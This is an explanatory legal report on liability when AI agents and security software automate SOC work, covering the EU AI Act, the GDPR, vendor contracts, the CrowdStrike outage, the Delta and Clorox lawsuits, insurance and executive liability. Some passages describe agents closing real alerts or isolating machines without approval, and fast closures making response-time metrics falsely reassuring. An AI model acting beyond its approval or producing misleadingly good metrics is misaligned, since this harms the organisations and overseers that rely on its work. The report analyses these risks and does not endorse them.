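Critical infrastructure is the high-risk use in Annex III of the Act closest to a SOC's work. It covers safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes." The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of excluded components, including software that detects unauthorized access and software that identifies suspicious email addresses. Hospitals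 aren't on the infrastructure list, so the hospital's agent would fall outside this category even if it did more than cybersecurity.

The word "solely" matters most to utilities. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft excludes from the category software that watches an electricity grid's networks for cyberattacks, but includes software that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load or stability. A product that does both would be hard to exclude. The rule also applies only to operators that a member state has designated as critical, so the same product could be high-risk at one power company and not at another.

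An agent that closes alerts or locks accounts therefore doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight. A company that has no one overseeing the agent may still break another law, usually the GDPR, NIS2 or DORA.

Software that watches employees can be high-risk, because Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate people's performance and behavior at work. The draft guidelines exempt tools that an employer uses only to protect property and company assets. Many SOCs use software that learns how each employee normally behaves and flags unusual conduct, such as copying thousands of files before resigning. Whether this software is high-risk depends on what else the employer does with the results. Software that manages the analysts can also fall under the rules.

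| Software | High-risk under the draft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags unusual file copying to the SOC only | Probably not | It only protects company assets |
| Sends the same risk scores to managers for appraisals | Probably | It evaluates employees' behavior |
| Rates analysts by tickets closed per hour | Probably | It measures their performance |
| Gives the hardest alerts to analysts with the best record | Probably | It allocates work by individual behavior |
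| Assigns alerts by shift and by certificate held | Probably not | It uses objective criteria tied to the job |

The table applies the draft's general criteria to SOCs, which the draft does not discuss in this context. A company could easily end up with a high-risk system by accident, for example if a vendor adds an analyst-ranking dashboard to a previously exempt alert platform.

A system in the EU AI Act's high-risk category stays there even if a human approves its decisions. The European Commission says that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. Systems that do only minor preparatory work can be exempt, and human involvement can help show that a tool qualifies. But this exemption isn't open to systems that profile people, as an employee risk score does.

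The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postpones the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Older high-risk systems are covered only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Security software vendors often change the underlying models, and it isn't obvious how large a change has to be to count as significant.

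The same regulation softened the AI literacy duty, which applies whatever the risk category. Companies using AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

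### When a lockout becomes a legal decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent.

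Most lockouts are too minor for Article 22 to apply. It almost certainly doesn't apply if software ends the session of an employee who seemed to sign in from London and New York, and the employee is back at work after a ten-minute call to the help desk. It could apply if a bank's software freezes a customer's account for a week and the customer can't pay the rent, or if a freelance driver loses access to the app that supplies all of their work. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act likewise treat a platform worker's permanent suspension as equivalent to ending the work relationship, and state that long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects.

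The length of a lockout depends on the company's staff as well as its software. Suppose a faulty rule locks 2,000 accounts and an employee needs five minutes to verify each owner, or 167 hours in all. The 26 analysts in the hypothetical SOC, with 83 productive hours a day between them, could finish in two days if they did nothing else. Ten analysts would need more than five days. The software makes the same decision in both cases, but with the smaller team the lockout is much more likely to have a significant effect on account owners rather than just inconvenience them.

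An analyst's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the analyst really decides. European data protection authorities have said that a token review doesn't count. In a 2023 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, if an analyst confirms every lockout the software proposes after two seconds' thought, those lockouts may still count as automated decisions.

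A company could rely on the exception for contracts by arguing that it can't provide a safe account without being able to lock it immediately. That argument is good for the first few minutes of a lockout but weaker by the sixth day, because a person could have checked the decision by then. Under this exception, the company must also let the affected person contest the decision and reach someone who can intervene, which is difficult if there is no longer a night shift and the help desk is closed until Monday. The exception for decisions authorized by law may also help, since the preamble to the GDPR mentions laws on service security, but Article 32 doesn't expressly authorize automatic lockouts.

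EduVerse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new rules depend on whether a decision had meaningful human involvement, and they allow more automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards such as human intervention on request.

### Reasonable care or neglect?

A company that cuts analysts after automating can find support in both penalty cases, and so can its critics.

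The company would point out that Capita's device stayed on the network because isolating it required a person. Software that isolates a laptop within seconds would have beaten an attacker who needed four hours. The company could add that many SOCs left most of their alerts unread before automation. Article 32 refers to the state of the art, and the ICO criticized Capita for working by hand.

Critics would reply that both organizations also had too few people with enough time. Even with automation, someone has to act on the alerts the software passes on, and those are the dangerous ones. A staff cut also leaves records of its date, the money saved and perhaps a warning from the SOC manager, and it shows that the company had the money to pay those people.

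The company's argument is strong for containment and much weaker for automatic closure. Capita's response times exposed its failings, but software that closes 900 of 1,000 alerts within seconds meets a one-hour target for all 900, including any that were real attacks. A SOC could therefore report its best response times ever while missing more attacks, and regulators who rely on response times would be wrongly reassured.

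A company can prepare a better defense before it cuts staff. It can stage attacks and record how many the software closes, measure how quickly people handle the alerts that still reach them, and repeat both tests with the smaller team. Changes in response times are easier to detect. If a team handles 100 high-priority alerts a month and normally meets its target for 95% of them, a fall to 85% is very unlikely to be chance, so managers would know within weeks that the cut had gone too far. These records wouldn't prove that the software was safe, and no law sets an acceptable number of missed attacks, but they would show that the company looked at the risk before it took the saving, which Capita and FIIG could not do.

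No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI agent was right to close an alert or isolate a machine. The Capita case comes closest. The ICO held the company responsible for a rating that software had set too low, but this was ordinary detection software, and because Capita settled, no tribunal tested the ICO's reasoning. Both penalties came more than two and a half years after the attacks. At that pace, a ruling on a breach this month would come in mid-2029.

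## When is the software vendor or outside provider liable?

After a breach, a company still answers to its regulator, even if it recovers some of the cost from its software vendor or monitoring provider. The amount it can recover depends mostly on the contract and is usually no more than the fees it paid, unless it can prove the supplier did something much worse than make an ordinary mistake.

### What the standard terms promise

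CrowdStrike sells Falcon, endpoint detection software that can also stop a program or isolate a machine. CrowdStrike's published terms, which apply to any customer without a separate agreement, cap the company's liability at the total fees for the product over the subscription term. Under those terms, neither side owes the other for lost profits, lost revenue or lost data, even if the loss was foreseeable.

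Kyndryl paid another vendor about $600,000 a year for its software. Under a three-year contract with a liability cap like CrowdStrike's, Kyndryl could recover at most $1.8 million, less than a fifth of the $10.22 million average cost of a US breach. It would probably recover less, because much of the cost of a breach is lost business.

The cap covers every kind of legal claim, whether the mistake came from a person, a fixed rule or a language model. Under the terms, the customer also acknowledges that CrowdStrike doesn't guarantee it will find every threat, and agrees not to hold the company responsible for the ones it misses.

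CrowdStrike promises that its products will work without "Error", which it defines as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the documentation describes. That definition suits older software better than AI agents. A fixed rule fails the same way every time, but an agent may judge the same alert differently on a second run, so the customer might be unable to show that wrongly closing an alert was an Error. A customer who can show it gets a reasonable attempt at a fix, or a refund for the unused part of the subscription.

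Customers are also responsible for everything done under their user accounts and for any contractor who runs the software on their behalf. If a hospital hires a managed security provider to operate Falcon and the provider breaks the terms, CrowdStrike can treat that as the hospital's breach. CrowdStrike also warns in the terms that its products are not designed for uses where a failure could cause death or injury, such as direct or indirect life support, and makes the customer responsible for safe use there. A hospital that lets the software isolate computers in intensive care would therefore have a weak claim against CrowdStrike if a patient were harmed.

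Another clause makes it harder to find out how often the software is wrong. It bars customers from running "stress tests" or publishing any performance data, although they may compare the software with other products for internal use. A company that wants to measure the miss rate by staging attacks should get written permission first, and it can't share the result with other buyers. This helps explain why buyers rely on vendors' own accuracy figures.

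BT, the British telecom company, runs a managed service built on CrowdStrike's software. In one of its packages, BT's SOC may quarantine a compromised device automatically. The client signs a policy document that lists the devices on which BT may act, and BT disclaims responsibility for the impact on them. BT releases a device only after the client has cleaned it up and told BT. If software quarantines a machine on Friday evening and the client has no weekend staff, the machine may stay offline until Monday, and BT is not responsible for that delay under the contract.

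These two sets of terms seem fairly typical. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs a security company, told Security Management in 2024 that most cybersecurity vendor contracts exclude or cap such damages. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those terms rarely become public.

### A warranty with conditions

Some providers also offer a breach warranty, which pays the client a fixed amount if an attack succeeds. CrowdStrike includes one with Falcon Complete, its service for monitoring clients' machines with its own staff and software. The warranty pays $2,000 for each affected machine, up to $1 million, or $2 million if the client also buys protection for user accounts. A client with 300 machines locked by ransomware could claim up to $600,000, but would need 1,000 affected machines to reach the higher limit.

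CrowdStrike's warranty covers only ransomware, so it pays nothing if an intruder copies a client's data without using ransomware. The client must also keep the recommended settings on at all times, run a recent version of the software, and require multi-factor login on services that face the internet. An older version of the warranty specifically excluded incidents that resulted from a client exempting a machine from checks, weakening the settings or ignoring instructions. A tired engineer who exempts a server to cut false positives could therefore cost the client its payout.

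CrowdStrike has insured itself against warranty claims. In a June 2026 filing, it reported that it had not incurred any material costs from its warranties and indemnities. This may be because few Falcon Complete clients suffer ransomware, or because few claims meet the conditions. CrowdStrike is also large enough that it could pay several $2 million claims before the total became material.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

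On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to its Falcon security software on customers' Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, published less than three weeks later, the file made Falcon look for a twenty-first input value when it had received only 20. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, often at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that 97% were running again by 24 July and puts the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion.

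Customers had not approved the file. They could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not configuration files of this type. CrowdStrike also did not stage the release by trying the file on a small group of machines before sending it to the rest. It has since promised staged releases and more control for customers.

The outage is the largest example of security software causing harm by acting on customers' machines without their approval, though it involved no attacker or misjudged alert. It gives some idea of who pays. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, lists net expenses from the incident of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million the year after. CrowdStrike incurred another $18 million by the end of April 2026. The total of $196 million is less than 4% of the estimated $5.4 billion. It excludes the discounts and extra products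 that CrowdStrike gave customers, but even so, customers and their insurers evidently bore most of the loss.

CrowdStrike's standard warranty does not cover faults that arise because the customer failed to install an update. A customer that waits a week to see whether an update is safe may therefore lose its warranty for that week, but installing the update immediately carries the risk that it is faulty, as Delta's was.

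### Why Delta has to prove gross negligence

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days after the CrowdStrike outage, compared with about 1,500 at United Airlines, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta estimates that it lost more than $500 million. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, and CrowdStrike sued Delta. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update that caused the outage without even minimal testing or a staged deployment, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

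The contract between Delta and CrowdStrike caps damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said that Georgia law would limit any award to "single-digit millions of dollars", according to ch-aviation. Delta's claim is therefore worth less than $10 million if the cap holds, and perhaps 50 times as much if it doesn't.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Under Georgia law, gross negligence is a failure to take even the care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. Courts in Georgia and many other US states generally refuse to let a contract excuse a company from its own gross negligence. Otherwise, a vendor whose contract limited its liability to a refund could skip every test and owe the customer nothing more.

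In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to proceed. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and on the CrowdStrike president's admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". But a judge at that stage has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim because of limits in the contract, and Delta had withdrawn two other claims.

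CrowdStrike considers the ruling a partial victory. Its argument, reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, depends on Georgia's economic loss rule. Under this rule, a company that suffers only financial harm from a broken contract normally has to sue under the contract and accept its limits. According to CrowdStrike, the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals. If so, Delta would have to prove both that CrowdStrike was extremely careless and that it owed Delta a duty beyond the contract.

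By June 2026 the case was in discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, and CrowdStrike told investors that it could not estimate its possible losses. AJC also described the suits as pending that month. In 2024 Kolochenko thought the negligence claim had "little to no chances to succeed", but said that evidence produced during the case could change this.

Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying it never authorized the access that the update used. Ellerbe let this claim proceed too, which is relevant to vendors of AI agents because they also change their software remotely. A client that has agreed in writing to automatic model updates would find it much harder to claim trespass. It could still argue gross negligence if the vendor sent a new model to every client at once without first trying it on a few, since after July 2024 no vendor can plausibly claim ignorance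 of the risk.

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap limited what it might owe them. But Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their suit in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Curley's *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (2026) reports that an appeals court agreed in May 2026 and that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in September. The Act concerns airlines, so a bank's customers would not face the same obstacle.

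### Clorox and Cognizant: outsourced work done by people

Clorox, a household products company, blames a 2023 cyberattack on staff at Cognizant, the IT services company that ran its employee help desk from 2013 to 2023. According to Clorox, a hacker phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a password. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes transcripts from the lawsuit, in which an agent answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" The agent had not asked for an employee number or a manager's name.

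Clorox sued Cognizant in California in July 2025 for about $380 million. It claimed breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026 a judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but allowed most of the case to continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). As in Delta's case, no court has yet decided who is right.

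Clorox has a simpler case to make than most clients whose provider missed an attack, because a company with a written rule and a recording of someone breaking it doesn't need an expert to explain what reasonable care would have been. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) reports that help desk staff had to verify each caller through Clorox's MyID system and notify the right people after a reset. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox says it told them never to reset a password without checking who was asking.

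A client can get similar evidence about software by putting firm prohibitions in the contract and keeping the logs. The logs can show that the software broke a rule such as "Never isolate the patient records server without approval." A rule such as "Close only harmless alerts" is much weaker, because the vendor can reply that a careful analyst might have closed the same alert.

Cognizant argues that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and not to manage security. Providers of automated monitoring could similarly argue, for example, that the client had bought monitoring only for its laptops and the attacker came in through a cloud account. This defense is a greater risk for clients that have laid off their own analysts, since they may have nobody left to watch the systems the provider doesn't cover.

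Replacing outsourced staff with licensed software can also change what the client is entitled to expect. In its standard terms, CrowdStrike promises that people will perform services in a "professional and workmanlike manner", a standard that covers judgment, but it promises only that software will match its documentation. If an AI agent handed out the passwords and the documentation described it as an assistant that can make mistakes, the client might have no claim for breach of warranty.

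### What the new EU product rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, which would cover a faulty update file like CrowdStrike's.

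A contract can't exclude this liability, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it. But only natural persons can claim, or those acting on their behalf, such as an insurer that has compensated them. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data. It excludes data used for work and property used only for work.

| Harm | Claim against the software's manufacturer? |
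|---|---|
| A patient is injured because software disconnects a monitoring system | Yes, if the software was defective |
| Software wipes family photos from a phone that an employee also uses for work | Probably |
| A customer's stolen records appear online | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| A hospital cancels operations while its records are offline | No |
| An airline passenger pays for a hotel after a cancelled flight | No, because the loss is purely financial |

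Most losses from a missed attack or a wrongly isolated system fall on the business that bought the software, so the directive leaves most of them to be settled by contract. It also doesn't treat services as products. An analyst at a managed security provider who wrongly closes an alert would be providing a service, but software that makes the same mistake might count as a defective product. A provider that automates triage could therefore owe injured patients more than one that uses analysts.

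It will be hard to prove that a missed attack means the software was defective. People don't expect detection software to catch everything, and a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claim is easier to prove when the software wrongly isolates a medical device from the network, because the software itself caused the damage.

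### What insurers pay for

Businesses that can't recover their losses from a vendor often turn to their cyber insurance. United had split its coverage among several insurers, and seven of them paid its claim for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United is suing the remaining insurer, Homesite, for its $5 million share. Homesite replied that third parties had already fully compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

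United's claim suggests that insurers will cover an expensive failure of security software even when no attacker was involved. The same kind of coverage could apply to a wrong decision by an AI agent, but many policies pay for interruptions only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. Under such a policy, the insurer pays nothing if software wrongly isolates a server and an analyst reconnects it an hour later. With fewer analysts, the same mistake may last long enough to become an insured loss, so insurers have a reason to ask about staffing.

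Insurers have started to address AI in their policies, but in different ways. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording in 2024 to confirm that it covers security failures involving AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. A company's cyber policy could therefore cover an AI agent's mistake that its professional liability policy excludes. This gap is serious for a managed security provider, because its professional policy would normally cover client lawsuits over wrongly closed alerts.

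Many cyber policies don't mention AI, and the insurer decides coverage by the type of event, such as unauthorized access or a system failure. That generally favors the policyholder, because an intrusion still counts as one even if software closed the alert.

A staff cut can also endanger insurance coverage if it makes what the company told its insurer untrue. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication in its application. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that told its insurer that analysts watch its systems around the clock, but now relies on software alone at night, should correct that statement before it renews.

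An insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue the vendor in the client's place, but it has no better rights than the client had. If the contract caps damages at $1.8 million, the insurer can't recover more than that. Vendors' caps therefore raise costs for insurers, who presumably pass them on in premiums.

### Why neither side should carry the whole loss

Making the provider fully liable would weaken the client's incentive to reduce risk, even though liability caps look one-sided. The client decides which machines to cover, whether to require multi-factor login and how fast to repair an isolated computer, while the provider decides how many alerts to recheck and how carefully to test updates. Economists use the term double moral hazard for situations like this, where neither side can easily see how much effort the other is making and each is tempted to do less if the other pays for the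 damage.

Suppose a breach costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of happening in a given year. Careful work by the provider costs it $400,000 a year and lowers that chance by six percentage points, which saves $600,000 on average. Careful work by the client costs and saves the same. If both take care, the expected total cost is $1.6 million a year, made up of $800,000 in breach losses and $800,000 in effort. That is the best possible result, but a contract that only divides the loss can't produce it:

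| Provider's share of the loss | Provider's gain from care | Client's gain from care | Who spends the $400,000 | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600,000 | Only the client | $1.8 million |
| Half | $300,000 | $300,000 | Neither | $2.0 million |
| All | $600,000 | $0 | Only the provider | $1.8 million |

If the provider is fully liable, it takes care but the client stops, because the provider pays for any breach the client's neglect causes. An equal split is worst because neither side takes care, since each would spend $400,000 to save only $300,000. Each would have to bear at least two-thirds of the loss for care to be worth its cost, so no split can motivate both. If care cost $200,000 instead, any split that left each side with at least one-third of the loss would work.

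A cap at the level of fees gives a result close to the first row. If the provider's liability stops at $600,000, careful work saves it only $36,000 a year in expected payments. The provider may still be careful because a public failure would drive clients away. But clients often can't tell a careful provider from a lucky one, especially if the contract forbids them to publish test results.

The harm from a vendor's mistake depends on the customer as well as the vendor. Delta and United received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, but Delta cancelled more than four times as many flights. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and say it refused their help. The airlines also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove neglect by Delta. Still, a contract that made CrowdStrike pay for every cancelled flight would have given Delta less reason to prepare for an outage.

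Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, study the problem in a more general model of security outsourcing. They show that the usual contract, in which the provider refunds money after a breach, can't get both sides to make the best effort. They propose a contract between the provider and two or more clients, so that payments after one client's breach can also involve the others. In the example above, the provider and the breached client could then both lose enough to stay careful, because the extra money would go to another client. In practice, clients who may be competitors would have to sign one contract and tell each other about their breaches, which few would accept. A regulator that can fine both the client and the provider achieves something similar, since a fine adds to what each side stands to lose.

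In *Outsourcing Information Security*, Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014) examine a weakness in the common practice of hiring one provider both to prevent attacks and to detect them. Every breach the provider reports is one it failed to prevent, so a contract that penalizes breaches also discourages the provider from looking for them. Automatic closure makes this worse, because a provider that doesn't recheck the alerts its software closes can truthfully say it knows of very few mistakes.

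A client need not rely on liability alone if it pays for work that it can check. The contract could specify how many analysts are on duty at night and how many closures they recheck, and require notice before the provider reduces either. It could also let an outside tester stage attacks and tie part of the fee to the result. With 40 staged attacks a year, a provider whose miss rate rose from 10% to 20% after a staff cut would miss about eight instead of four. At a 10% miss rate, the chance of missing eight or more would be only about 4%.

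## Can analysts, security chiefs and directors be held responsible?

Contracts and insurance determine which company pays for a missed attack, but the people involved can also lose their jobs, owe money or face criminal charges. So far, courts and regulators have mostly punished individuals for hiding security failures or vouching for things they hadn't checked. No court appears to have made an analyst pay for closing an alert that turned out to be real.

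### Directors and the duty to oversee

Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive requires a company's management body to approve its security measures and oversee how they are carried out. Member states must ensure that this body "can be held liable" if the company breaks its security duties. Members of the body must also take training so that they can identify risks and judge how security practices affect the company's services. A director who has taken this training can't easily claim not to have understood the risks of replacing night-shift staff with software.

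The harshest personal sanction is a temporary ban on working as chief executive. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that it applies only to "essential" organizations, the more critical of the directive's two classes. The authority can ask for the ban only after the company has failed to comply with an order and then missed a deadline for doing so, and the ban ends once the company fixes the problem. A chief executive might therefore be banned if the company refused an order to staff the night shift, but not over a single missed alert.

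NIS2 leaves national law to decide whom a director has to pay. Germany put the directive into force in December 2025 through a revised IT security act, which imposes new duties on countless industries, according to Schreiber's *Das neue BSIG 2025 bringt neue Cybersicherheitspflichten für unzählige Branchen* (2026). The heading of section 38 gives managers a duty to "implement" the measures, a stronger word than the directive's "approve" (HiSolutions, *Schulungspflicht für Geschäftsleitungen besonders wichtiger und wichtiger Einrichtungen*, 2025). Under ordinary company law, managers who breach this duty must compensate their own company for damage that was their fault.

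Because managers are liable to the company, customers can't use section 38 to sue them. Someone acting for the company has to bring the claim, such as the supervisory board or, if the company fails, its insolvency administrator. German company law also protects business decisions that managers made on adequate information and in the company's interest. A manager who cut the night shift after seeing how many staged attacks the software caught would have a good defense, but one who had seen only the expected savings would not. No court appears to have applied section 38 to a manager yet.

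In the US, directors have less to fear from their shareholders. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders who sue over poor oversight have to show that the directors acted in bad faith. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to break into customers' systems.

The FTC has been tougher on one chief executive, James Cory Rellas of the alcohol delivery company Drizly. After hackers took data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers, the FTC issued an order in January 2023 that binds Rellas personally. If he runs another company that holds data on more than 25,000 people, he has to set up a security program there. The FTC's complaint alleged, among other things, that Rellas had filled other senior posts but never hired an executive responsible for security. This may be the closest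 any regulator has come to punishing an individual for a staffing decision.

### What two security chiefs told others

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023 over what they had told investors. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website that described strong access controls, while Brown's staff were discussing serious weaknesses.

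In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack once it knew of it, but let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed. Given Brown's position and his duty to monitor the company's security, the judge wrote, "the only rational inference is that Brown knew of" the weaknesses (quoted by the law firm Parker Poe, 2024). The judge had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, so this was not a finding against Brown.

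The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds and the company's security chief, Timothy G. Brown, in November 2025, "in the exercise of its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) bars the agency from suing again over the same conduct, and neither side pays the other's costs. The SEC said the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case, so other CISOs can take only limited comfort from it.

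The judge's inference could still matter to a company that automates its SOC. Suppose its website promises that "expert analysts watch your systems around the clock", and the CISO reapproves that sentence after software has replaced the night analysts. The CISO could hardly claim not to have known that no analysts were working at night.

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is the only one of the two who has been convicted. The facts come from the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Uber hired him in 2015, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach, and he testified to the FTC about the company's encryption. In October 2016 hackers used login keys they found in Uber's code to download the unencrypted names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. It was the same kind of break-in the FTC was already investigating.

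Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as authorized research. Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, and later falsely told a new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. Uber also dismissed its legal director of security, Craig Clark, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up* (2022).

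A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means knowing of a felony and concealing it. He received three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). His appeal failed, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

Neither crime fits a missed alert, because both require knowledge, and an analyst or CISO who believes an alert was harmless has nothing to conceal. The risk begins when someone discovers the mistake. Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The judges saw no need to decide that, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused Uber to break it. Swift (2025), in *Former Uber security chief Sullivan's conviction affirmed by US appeals court*, quotes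 the judges on "the importance of transparency even in failure situations". A SOC manager who deletes a wrongly closed alert from a report to investigators could be in similar trouble, even though the duty to report belongs to the company.

### The technology chief who vouched for a supplier

The British case, which involves no lie, began in April 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by an outside supplier from its parent group. The platform failed immediately, affecting all of TSB's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank took until December to return to normal. It paid £32.7 million in redress to customers and later a £48.65 million penalty.

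The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer. Abarca had told the board that the supplier was ready, but had not made sure that TSB had enough evidence of this from the supplier or kept reassessing the supplier's capacity. His fine was £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling, and TSB's own penalty was about 600 times as large.

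The regulator could act against Abarca because British banks have to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, and his included outsourcing. The rule requires "reasonable steps", so a manager who checks properly and is still wrong should not be penalised. A similar case could easily arise with an AI agent if a bank executive told the board that the agent could take over triage at night, relying on the vendor's accuracy figures without testing it on the bank's own alerts. Most companies outside finance are not subject to such a regime, so their executives would answer to the board instead.

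### Analysts are easier to fire than to sue

Customers harmed by a breach sue the company rather than the analyst, because employers are normally liable for what their staff do at work and have far more money. The employer could in principle try to recover the loss from the analyst, but at the US labor cost used earlier, it would take 82 years of an analyst's entire pay and benefits to cover a breach of average cost.

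German labor courts also limit what an employer can recover from employees. Employees generally pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and all of it only for gross negligence. Even then, courts may reduce the amount if the loss is out of proportion to the employee's wages. Managing directors don't get this protection, so a director who negligently cuts the night shift can owe more than an equally negligent analyst working that shift.

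Dismissal is the more realistic danger. Most US employers can dismiss an analyst without proving fault. In the UK, an employment tribunal can consider whether a dismissal was reasonable, and an analyst with an impossible workload would have a strong argument. Companies rarely announce that they have fired a junior employee, so nobody knows how often this happens.

The best-known missed alert led to the resignations of two senior executives. In 2013 security software detected malware that intruders had planted on the network of the US retailer Target. A monitoring team in Bangalore alerted the SOC in Minneapolis, which didn't act in time, and the attackers took 40 million card numbers. Target had switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Its chief information officer resigned in March 2014 and its chief executive in May. Target didn't publicly announce disciplining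 any analysts.

Equifax, the credit bureau that lost data on more than 140 million people in 2017, fired Graeme Payne, a senior technology manager, the day before its former chief executive testified to Congress. According to a 2018 report by the Republican staff of the House oversight committee, the stated reason was that Payne hadn't forwarded an email about a software flaw. Hundreds of other employees had received it, and forwarding such notices wasn't part of Payne's job.

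### When nobody seems to be at fault

Whether someone will be punished for a mistake is a separate question from whether they deserve to be. People usually think blame is fair only if the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might go wrong. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who excused acts done under force or through ignorance.

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets both conditions for responsibility. A manufacturer can answer for an ordinary machine because its designers know how the machine will behave. But a learning machine changes its behavior through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic,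 or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they do.

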